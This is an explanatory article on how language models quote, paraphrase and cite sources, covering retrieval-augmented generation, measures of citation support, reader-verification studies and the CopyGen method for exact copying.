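# When AI models should copy a source word for word and when they should rephrase it

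## What it means to copy, paraphrase or cite a source

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often use one to get information from documents, such as the late-payment clause in a contract, the dose of a drug or the gist of an article. The model can copy the document's words exactly (a verbatim copy) or put the same information into different words (a paraphrase). It can also write an answer from what it learned in training and add a citation, which points to a document that should support the answer.

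Journalists, lawyers and scholars have worked out conventions for when to copy a source and when to rephrase it. Researchers who work on language models have studied citation far more than quotation. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on linking a model's text to evidence. Of these, 75% dealt with citation, 62% with attribution (the broader task of linking a statement to its source) and 13% with quotation.

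### Why a model retypes what it quotes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The next word has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and a 0.33 probability of being "the", and a few other words share most of the rest. Software picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the answer ends.

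A document that a user pastes in becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next word. This makes the document's wording much more probable, so a model that has to quote a sentence from it will usually give the right next word a high score. But an ordinary model has no separate operation for copying. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that every prediction comes from one final layer that scores the whole vocabulary, whether the word is new or appeared three lines earlier. That layer has to predict many repeated tokens, since about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, already occur earlier in the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens. Godey and Artzi add a second component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there, though still one token at a time.

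When a model quotes a source, it therefore normally generates the passage again, although a correct version already exists. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, call this "both error-prone and computationally unnecessary". Even rare errors can matter. If a model picks the right token 999 times in 1,000, independently each time, the probability that it reproduces a 500-token passage without error is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%.

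Software can do the copying instead of the model. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models, splits a document into sentences and has the model write each claim with a code for the sentences that support it. The software then replaces the code with the text of those sentences and their location. The quoted text does not count as model output because the model did not write it. The quotation matches the text in the file, but the model still chooses which sentences to cite and can choose badly. In constrained decoding, the model writes the text itself while software blocks certain tokens, such as all those that do not continue some passage in the source.

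### Open book and closed book

All of this assumes that the source is in the model's input, which researchers call the open-book setting. In the closed-book setting, the model has only the question and what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the network. The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), in which Roberts and colleagues trained models to answer from the question alone to measure how much knowledge they had stored.

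A closed-book model can still reproduce a famous passage, but it has no source to check the wording against. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) lists possible continuations of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, each with the probability that a model gives it. The exact wording has a probability of 0.143. A version missing only the final full stop has 0.148, so the most likely single output differs from the original by one character. Engineers call the unintended output of memorised text like this "regurgitation".

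Most open-book systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents first and then has a model answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question a retriever picked the five or ten passages closest in meaning, and a generator wrote the answer with a passage placed next to the question. In symbols, a closed-book model gives an answer $y$ to a question $x$ the probability

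$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{1:i-1}$ are the tokens before it. With a retrieved passage $z$ in the input, each factor becomes $p(y_i \mid x,\, z,\, y_{1:i-1})$. (With several passages, the system averages over them, weighted by the retriever's scores.) The passage changes the probabilities and nothing else. The answer still comes out token by token.

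The passage helps the model answer correctly. On Natural Questions, a standard test, the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in their comparison. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of an open model with and without a passage, and found that the passage raised accuracy sharply at every size, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic RAG" for newer systems in which the model decides when to search, what to search for and whether to search again.

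A model given a source may still answer from memory. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system of Lewis and colleagues was still right 11.8% of the time. A single phrase can also draw on both source and memory. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a retrieved passage strongly influenced the first token of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but that influence then faded, and the model could finish the title from memory. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model can also write a whole answer from memory and then add a citation that fits but had no part in producing the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that up to 57% of citations in RAG output are of this kind.

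### Matching words, backing a claim, being right

People who call an answer "well sourced" may mean any of three things. Quotation fidelity means that the text inside the quotation marks matches the source exactly. Support means that the source, read in context, backs the claim. Source reliability means that the source's content is correct and current, regardless of how the answer uses it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a statement *s* as supported if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, *s*", where P is the cited passage. The passage does not have to use the same words as the statement. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that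 Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it never mentions his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures.

In an invented example, a hospital leaflet contains this sentence about a drug: "Adults take 10 mg of Corvexin once a day; adults with kidney disease take 5 mg." Each answer below passes two of the three checks and fails the other.

| The answer | The leaflet | Quotation fidelity | Support | Source reliability |
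|---|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy adult takes 10 mg: "Adults take 10 mg of Corvexin once a day" | Out of date; the correct dose is now 5 mg | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| A patient with kidney disease takes 10 mg: "Adults take 10 mg of Corvexin once a day" | Correct and current | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| A healthy adult takes 10 mg: "The adult dose of Corvexin is 10 mg daily" | Correct and current | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

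The misquotation in the bottom row would hurt nobody here, but misquoting a witness or a court as loosely could do real damage. It is also the easiest failure to catch, since a simple program can compare the quotation with the source. To catch the kidney error, a person or model has to read the whole sentence. The outdated leaflet is the hardest to catch, because nothing in it shows that it is out of date.

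Deployed systems show the same separation. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and scored 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of them, the answer distorted the cited page. (The paper calls this fidelity, but it concerns meaning, and so support.) In 27.1%, the source was of the wrong type for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. A third, rarer failure was citing a page whose purpose clashed with the question. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, which is the rate expected by chance. Across models, the two main rates even moved in opposite directions. GPT-5 distorted 42.3% of what it cited and used unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku's rates were 12.3% and 30.1%.

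These figures are better evidence of whether a source supports a claim than of whether the source is reliable. Seo and colleagues rated the type of publication and did not check whether the page was correct, so they could fail an accurate blog post or pass an outdated official page.

### How training can favour one kind of answer

Learning to predict text does not settle when a model should quote. Developers shape that afterwards, often with preference training: they collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark one of each pair as better, and adjust the model to favour it. A widely used version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

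$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of}\ \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w)}, \qquad g_l = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a prompt and $y_l$ is the other one. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after seeing the prompt, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this training began. Each fraction measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so 1 means no change and 2 means the answer has become twice as likely. The logarithms turn these ratios into $g_w$ and $g_l$, which are positive for answers that have become more likely and negative for those that have become less likely. Subtracting $g_l$ from $g_w$ gives the preferred answer's lead over the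 other. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts that lead into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability of ranking the pair correctly. The outer logarithm and the minus sign make the loss small when that number is close to 1, and the average is over all the pairs in the data set.

The remaining symbol, $\beta$, controls how far the model has to move from the reference. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the relative gain is four. With $\beta = 1$, that gain brings $\sigma$ to 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the relative gain must be 4<sup>10</sup>, about a million, for $\sigma$ to reach 0.8. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model close to the reference.

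The training objective depends only on the preferred answer's lead over the other one, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the other falls faster. The objective also has no term for a source or for the truth. If the preferred answer in each pair is always the one with the longer quotation, the model will learn to quote at length, whether or not the quotations answer the question.

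Reinforcement learning from a reward uses scores instead of pairs. The model writes an answer, a fixed rule or a second trained model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on distance from the starting model keeps the answers in the range where the score is still meaningful.

### What speaks for exact wording, and against it

The clearest reason to copy a source word for word is precision. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a software access key and a contract clause, where one wrong character can break a program or change an obligation. Doses and statistics also seem to need exact copying. Most sentences don't, but it is less clear exactly which ones do.

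A quotation is also easy to check in principle, because a reader can search the source for the exact words. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) count quick verification among the main benefits of models that cite. But they also say that readers trust a statement more when it has a citation, and are unlikely to look up every one. Do people check quotations more readily than paraphrases, and do they catch more errors when they do?

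Quotation marks credit the author of copied words, and copying without them is plagiarism even where it breaks no law. Shaier and colleagues expect that knowing which text is verbatim will help prevent copyright violations, but they concede that their proposal does not solve copyright issues. A long quotation may still infringe copyright even if it is credited. It is unclear whether training can reward models for relying on good sources without also rewarding them for copying those sources.

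One reason to rephrase is that sources seldom contain a sentence written for the question at hand. Someone who asks how old Harrison was wants "25", not a paragraph of dates. Lewis and colleagues saw an advantage in generating answers even when a system could extract them, because a generator can combine several documents and use those that contain clues but not the answer itself. A string of excerpts in different styles is also tiring to read, and a citation on every statement makes it worse. It is unclear how much accuracy a model loses when it rephrases, and whether the errors are in harmless words or in numbers and qualifiers.

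A model can also reproduce a source accurately when the source itself is wrong. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented and mismatched references as a shrinking problem, but untrustworthy sources as one that scale will not fix. The optimism about references seems premature, given the distortion rate that Seo and colleagues measured. The worry about sources seems right, since copying an old leaflet accurately does not make it current. Restricting a system to a vetted collection helps, but leaves some questions unanswered. On the open web, as Shaier and colleagues note, many pages may still name Barack Obama as the current US president. A model that quotes such a page repeats the error. Rephrasing lets a model draw on what it learned in training, which might correct the error but might also turn a correct figure into a wrong one.

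## How quotation and paraphrase compare for readers

Readers check quotations faster than paraphrases, but they find answers made of quotations less useful. The most direct evidence comes from *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), in which people rated answers to the same questions in several forms, from bare excerpts to free rewriting. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (2023) had proposed a similar scale to measure how much a model borrows from copyrighted or licensed sources. Worledge and colleagues focused more on what a reader has to do to check an answer.

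### Five points on one scale

At the extractive end of the scale, an answer consists of text from the sources, like a page of search results. At the abstractive end, the model rewords the sources, leaves things out and adds claims of its own. Worledge and colleagues define five "operating points" by comparing each sentence of an answer, $u$, with the set of quotes it cites, $Q$. They write $Q \Rightarrow u$ if the quotes, read in context, support everything in the sentence, and $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ if the sentence also conveys everything in the quotes.

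One of their examples is a question about the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. Source A contains "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system", and source B contains "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". The answers in the table are illustrations that use only these two quotes.

| Operating point | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u = q$: each part of the answer is a single quote | "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system." (A) "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)." (B) |
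| Quoted | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and the sentence contains every quote word for word, in quotation marks | "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" (A), and it "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" (B). |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | No moon in the solar system is bigger than Jupiter's moon Ganymede (A), which measures 5,268 km (3,270 miles) across (B). |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km across (A, B). |
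| Abstractive | $Q \Rightarrow$ the cited claims in $u$; other claims may have no citation | Jupiter's largest moon, which Galileo discovered in 1610, is 5,268 km across (A, B). |

The entailed answer is the shortest and fits the question best, but neither source contains it, so a reader has to combine A, which identifies the moon, with B, which gives its size. The abstractive answer has the same citations but mentions Galileo, which neither quote does.

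### How the study worked

Worledge and colleagues first surveyed 200 people about where they look things up. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines when the stakes were high and chatbots for lower-stakes research tasks. They valued search engines for the variety of sources and for knowing where information came from, and chatbots for convenience and personalised answers.

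A separate group of 31 paid raters then judged answers to 480 questions of four kinds:

- ordinary Google searches
- Google searches with the instruction to explain the answer to a third-grader
- questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages
- health questions from consumers, with WebMD articles as sources

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote ten versions of the quoted answer to each question from relevant passages, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. The extractive answer listed the passages those quotes came from. For the other three points, GPT-4 rewrote the quoted answer. Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources and a Google tool called Vertex then looked for citations. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot as of August and September 2024.

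Raters scored fluency and perceived usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged citation precision (whether a citation supports at least one claim in its sentence) and citation coverage (whether a sentence's citations together support all of its claims). The researchers timed each coverage judgement and divided the time by the same rater's average for quoted sentences, so that slow readers would not distort the comparison.

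### What rewriting gained and lost

Fluency and usefulness rose as answers became more abstractive. Compared with the extractive answers, those from GPT-4 with Vertex scored about 200% higher on usefulness and more than 50% lower on coverage. Their sentences also took three times as long to check as quoted ones. The usefulness figure is hard to interpret, because on a scale from 1 to 3, going from the worst score to the best is a rise of only 200%. The researchers presumably rescaled the ratings first, and the order of the systems is more informative than the percentage.

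The detailed counts show where the coverage went. The last column is the share of sentences whose citations did not support everything in them.

| System | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 9.7% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11.3% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 14.8% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 23.8% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 56.5% |
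| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 83.2% |

Coverage fell by less than two percentage points from quotation to paraphrase, and by about three and a half more from paraphrase to entailed answers. Most of the loss came from adding new claims, and above all from looking for citations after the answer was finished. The overall fall is therefore a poor measure of the effect of paraphrase itself.

Paraphrase slowed readers' checking. When a quoted answer was reworded without being shortened, its sentences took over 40% longer to check. Checking times also rose as answers became more abstractive when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences, so errors alone do not explain the delay. Entailed answers had far fewer words than quoted ones but took at least about as long to check in full.

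The errors in rewritten answers were also harder to spot. When a quoted sentence lacked full support, it usually had no citation, which a reader can easily see. In two thirds of the failures in entailed answers, a citation supported only part of the sentence. The researchers confirmed only three bad citations among the 1,383 in quoted answers, and all three took words out of context. For example, an answer about Indian property law quoted a statement from an exam question that asked students whether the statement was correct.

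How much rewriting helped depended on the question. When the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer described both directors but never said yes or no. About half of the low-rated quoted answers to such multi-step questions had this fault. Paraphrasing could not fix it, because a paraphrase has to carry the same information as the quotes. The entailed answer to the film question began with "No". For the third-grader questions, 72% of low-rated quoted answers were in an unsuitable style, with words like "bicameral". Paraphrasing helped with these questions, and entailed answers were better still. Quoted answers to ordinary searches had no one main fault. Some were too long, some missed the relevant part of a passage, and others were based on passages that did not contain the answer.

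The most common complaint about quoted answers to health questions was their length. One person asked how often to check their blood sugar and got nine quotations, including instructions for pricking a finger. Paraphrasing these answers did not make them more useful, but entailed answers were shorter and scored higher. Still, only 25 of 129 quoted health answers fell short of the top usefulness score, a smaller share than for any other kind of question.

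### Which form for which use

Worledge and colleagues recommend more extractive answers for health advice than for something like party ideas. They suggest extractive or quoted answers for lawyers searching case documents and clinicians reading patient histories, where the stakes are high and the text is already usable. Simplifying a medical record or a contract calls for a paraphrased or entailed answer, because quotations cannot change the style. Experts still have to check the result, since no answer type was both easy to check and highly useful. Answers for brainstorming and creative writing can be fully abstractive.

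A single answer can also quote the sentences that matter most and paraphrase the rest, as journalists do. This seems the most promising of the recommendations, but the system needs a way to recognise those sentences, and the study did not test one.

### Weak points in the comparison

GPT-4 rewrote the quoted answer, so the quoted and rewritten versions contained the same material, which makes their wording easier to compare. But the rewritten versions also lacked anything the quoted answer had missed. For a question about who played a character's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the retrieved passages named Elaine Stritch, but the quoted answer said only "she". A model that paraphrased the passages directly might have done better.

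Software found the citations for quoted answers by matching the exact words, but GPT-4 had to work out which quotes supported each sentence of the rewritten answers. Some of the lost coverage may therefore reflect poor labelling rather than poor paraphrasing.

The raters were told in advance that every quotation matched its source word for word, so they only had to consider context. The timing results depend on that instruction, and readers of an ordinary chatbot have no such guarantee unless software checks or inserts the quotations.

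Ratings of perceived usefulness also don't measure accuracy. Raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether an answer was true, and the study assumed that the sources were reliable, so a false answer could score 3 if it was clear and concise.

The scores for GPT-4 and Gemini are now out of date. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen newer models to answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from medical guidelines and give a verbatim quote for every claim. Eleven of the fourteen gave an exact or nearly exact quote for over 90% of their claims, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a matching quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The best model for full support, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. One answer advised a pregnant woman to start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the quote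 gave only the dose, not the week. Much of the missing evidence was in the text the models had read, and searching that text for better quotes raised Opus's full-support figure to 85.1%. Another model judged whether the quotes supported the claims, though it agreed closely with two human annotators.

### Do readers catch the errors?

Worledge and colleagues timed readers but did not test whether citations helped them notice false answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) by having 162 people check AI answers about three articles on animal conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs from it, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

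Readers judged answers fastest with the explanation, taking 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for the paragraphs and 46 for the article. But they accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct. The reported averages imply that they caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers, compared with 74% for readers of the article and 81% for readers of the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because readers with the explanation rarely rejected a correct answer.

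Readers may therefore check quickly either because the evidence is clear or because they have stopped looking. The result favours showing source text over an AI's account of it, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of wording, because the model was told to justify the answer while the paragraphs were neutral. For answers that summarised several points, readers did best with the full article, although its lead over the paragraphs was not statistically significant.

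Pointing readers to the evidence can also make them less critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to maths and reading problems. Highlighting the supporting facts cut their average time from 62 to 47 seconds, but it made them more likely to believe an answer even when it was wrong.

Experts can also accept a wrong AI answer when its sources seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct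 answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These last two samples are small. The physicians also judged support themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have led them both to rate the sources as supportive and to change their minds.

None of these three studies compared a quotation with a paraphrase of the same passage. The evidence that quotations are quicker to check still comes mainly from Worledge and colleagues. It is not yet known whether readers catch more errors in quoted answers.

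In everyday use, many readers have nothing to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. Where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, the chatbot had invoked research, experts or some other authority 31.9% of the time, but had given a web address only 1.33% of the time. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The transcripts do not record clicks, so some users may have opened a source without mentioning it. Others only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, so they were still relying on the system that had made the claim.

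## Why models miscopy text that is in front of them

Software can guarantee that a quotation matches its source, but a model that retypes the words can get them wrong even with the source in its input. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measures how often this happens and introduces CopyGen, a tool to prevent it. The small models tested failed about half the time, although ordinary training removed most of the failures. The best recent models copy short quotations almost perfectly but still fail on long, repetitive text.

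### A test of exact copying

The benchmark has four tasks, and every prompt tells the model to preserve the source's wording exactly:

- **Contracts:** extract named clauses from a company's legal filings, with headings and numbering, and return them in JSON, a text format that other software can read.
- **Literature:** return a passage from a scientific article, such as a laboratory procedure, given the section it is in and its opening words.
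- **Code:** explain briefly what a block of Python code does, then reproduce the block.
- **Random strings:** reproduce an invented string in the format of a private encryption key, where meaning gives no clue to the next character.

The measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to the expected text. Blank lines and, for code, a uniform shift in indentation don't count as differences. Any other difference, even one letter in a long key, makes the whole answer wrong.

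| Exact match (%) | Contracts | Literature | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 | 49.9 |

These are small open models, with about four or eight billion parameters. Their low contract scores don't reflect copying alone, because that task demands more. One sample request asks for four clauses, so an error in any of them fails the whole answer. In one of those clauses, a stray document number, "201380721_5", interrupts a sentence, and the expected answer includes it. A model that left the number out would score zero, even though its clause would be easier to read.

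In the sample literature task, by contrast, the source sentence contains a bracketed reference number that the expected answer omits, so a perfect copy would fail. It is unclear how many test items have faults like these, but some of the measured errors may be cases where models reasonably tidied the text.

### Drifting, overrunning and the source margin

Genuine copying errors mostly take two forms. In the first, the model writes a plausible but wrong token within the passage. For example, one model copying a key that contained "IPv" wrote "Ipv" but copied everything around it correctly. In the second, the model copies the passage correctly but doesn't stop at the end, and continues copying the text that follows.

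A model can also stop too early. When asked for a full procedure for inserting genetic material into cells, one model stopped after the first sentence and left out the next, which described how the researchers had treated the control cells.

To find out where such errors occur, Zhang and colleagues looked at the raw scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. They define the source margin as

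$$\Delta = o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v],$$

where $x$ is the next token in the source and $o[v]$ is the score of token $v$. The margin is therefore the source token's lead over its best rival. If it is positive, a model that always picks the top-scoring token will follow the source.

The table below uses invented numbers. In the first two rows, a model is copying a contract clause that ends with "the laws of New York." The next clause is headed "Notices."

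| Next token in the source | Its score | Best rival and its score | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "York", after "New" | 18.3 | "Jersey", 13.2 | 5.1 | 0 | 5.1 | Copy |
| "Notices", after the clause ends | 9.8 | closing quotation mark, 9.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Stop |
| "P", in a key containing "IPv" | 11.0 | "p", 11.3 | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0.6 | Copy |

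A margin of 5.1 makes "York" about 160 times as likely as "Jersey", so the model is in no danger of miscopying that word. At the end of the clause, "Notices" is only about 1.5 times as likely as the closing quotation mark, but the model still chooses it and continues into the next clause. A correction of −0.6 reverses the choice. The key needs a positive correction because the correct letter is slightly less likely than a wrong one.

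In Qwen3-8B, most tokens copied correctly have large positive margins, while drifts tend to fall just below zero and overruns just above it. A bonus for every source token would prevent some drifts but make overruns more likely, so a fixed rule cannot fix both. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, the average on the three document tasks rose only from 58.0% to 59.5%. A correction learned from examples raised it to 72.9%.

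### Earlier copy mechanisms

Researchers gave language models a separate way to copy long before CopyGen. The summarisation and dialogue systems of the mid-2010s had a fixed vocabulary and could not write a rare name that was missing from it. Gu and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with CopyNet, and See, Liu and Manning in 2017 with the pointer-generator network. The second of these gives a word $w$ the probability

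$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{i:\,x_i=w} a_i.$$

Here $P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$ is the probability of generating the word from the vocabulary, and $a_i$ is the share of the model's attention on position $i$ of the source. The sum covers every position where the word occurs. At each step the network also computes $p_{\text{gen}}$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between generating and copying. If a surname is missing from the vocabulary but gets 70% of the attention, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.2, its probability is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. CopyNet also adds a generating and a copying probability, but it scores the two options together instead of computing a separate balance.

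These mechanisms helped models reuse the right words, but their designers did not aim to reproduce whole passages without error. A later version, CopySpan, copies several tokens at a time. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on top of their three models, the average benchmark score was 32.1%, compared with 51.9% for the models alone. CopySpan often failed to recognise where the requested passage started and stopped.

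Constrained decoding, which DeepMind's GopherCite uses for its quotations, guarantees that the quoted words exist in the source, but the model can still choose the wrong passage or end the quotation in the wrong place. One such decoder scored 51.6% on average. It failed every contract question because it could not produce the JSON around the clauses, which was not in the source.

### When to copy, how far and when to stop

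CopyGen leaves the original model unchanged and adds three small networks, each of which uses the model's internal state to make one of the decisions needed for copying.

CopyGen's first network decides when to copy. At each step, CopyGen finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the answer that also appears in the source. If the run is shorter than five tokens, the model writes the next token as usual, since a short phrase can match by accident. Otherwise, the network uses the length of the run and the model's internal state to decide whether to copy.

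The second predicts how many tokens to copy. An overestimate is acceptable because the prediction is only a proposal. On the literature task with Qwen3-8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140.

The third determines when to stop. The original model scores each proposed token, and the network adds a correction to the token's margin. CopyGen then outputs the proposed text up to the first token whose corrected margin is zero or below. If the matching words occur in several places in the source, CopyGen tries the continuations and usually takes the one with the longest accepted text. If it accepts nothing, the model writes a single token, with the same kind of correction applied to tokens that would continue the source.

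The correction network learns from tokens inside the right passage, whose margins should be positive, and tokens beyond its end, whose margins should be negative. Most of these tokens are easy to classify, so training gives more weight to the borderline ones. With equal weights, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 77.0% to 63.7%. Without the correction, it was 60.5%, almost the same as the original model's, so nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from the correction. Predicting the length mainly makes the system faster.

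### What CopyGen gained

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of the tasks. The table gives the average exact match over the four tasks.

| Exact match (%) | Original | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.4 | 57.0 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3 | 77.0 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 49.9 | 76.9 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
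| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

Without fine-tuning, CopyGen raised exact match by about 35% relative to the original score, and on top of fine-tuning it added about 4%. It also made the original models about 15 times faster, because it can output a long passage in one step. The speedup was nearly six times in the optimised software that companies use to run models for many users.

Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that exact copying is a problem of control while the model is writing, and that models do not learn it as a by-product of training. Fine-tuning alone gained more than twice as many points as CopyGen alone, and on contracts it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3% to 96.5%. The 658 training examples for that task probably taught the model which headings, line breaks and stray numbers the expected answers keep, rather than how to copy letters.

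Almost three quarters of the extra gain from CopyGen after fine-tuning came from Qwen3-4B on random strings, where exact match rose from 56.0% to 90.4%. CopyGen did not improve the two larger models on contracts or literature once they had been fine-tuned. Its corrections also do not always transfer to new kinds of document. When trained only on scientific articles and code, CopyGen did not change Qwen3-8B's score on contracts.

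The case for CopyGen is therefore strongest where nobody can fine-tune the model or where speed matters. But it needs access to the model's scores and internal state, so outside developers cannot add it to a model they can reach only through a company's service.

### Larger models and short quotations

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, without CopyGen. It reproduced 99.2% of the random strings and 97.4% of the code blocks, but only 77.2% of the literature passages and 56.0% of the contract clauses. The result on random strings shows that the model has little trouble copying individual characters, so its failures on contracts more likely come from deciding what to include, where to stop and how to fit the text into JSON.

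Quotations in an ordinary answer are usually shorter. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions from scientific articles and support each claim with excerpts, which averaged 128 characters. Software looked for each excerpt on the lines the model had cited. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six, then sorted the excerpts the software could not match, including its own.

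| Excerpts (%) | Exact, on the cited lines | Ellipsis or wrong lines | Formatting differs | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
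| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

GPT-5.4 copies much more accurately than its score of 80% suggests, because most of its misses were excerpts shortened with an ellipsis. This is normal in quotation, though it can hide an important qualification. Most of the excerpts that still had no match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, but Mistral Small 4 also fabricated many. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 excerpts, so the small differences in the last columns deserve little weight.

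*Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), the clinical study by a different team of Zhang and colleagues, reports newer, higher figures. All 682 quotes from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the guideline character for character, as did 99.5% of the 1,065 from Claude Opus 5. The other Opus quotes differed only in details such as capital letters, symbols or spacing. GPT-5.4 reached 94.3% and used no ellipses, so its lower score on the veterinary questions seems to reflect the task more than its ability. Small models still struggled, and only 44.8% of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 were exact.

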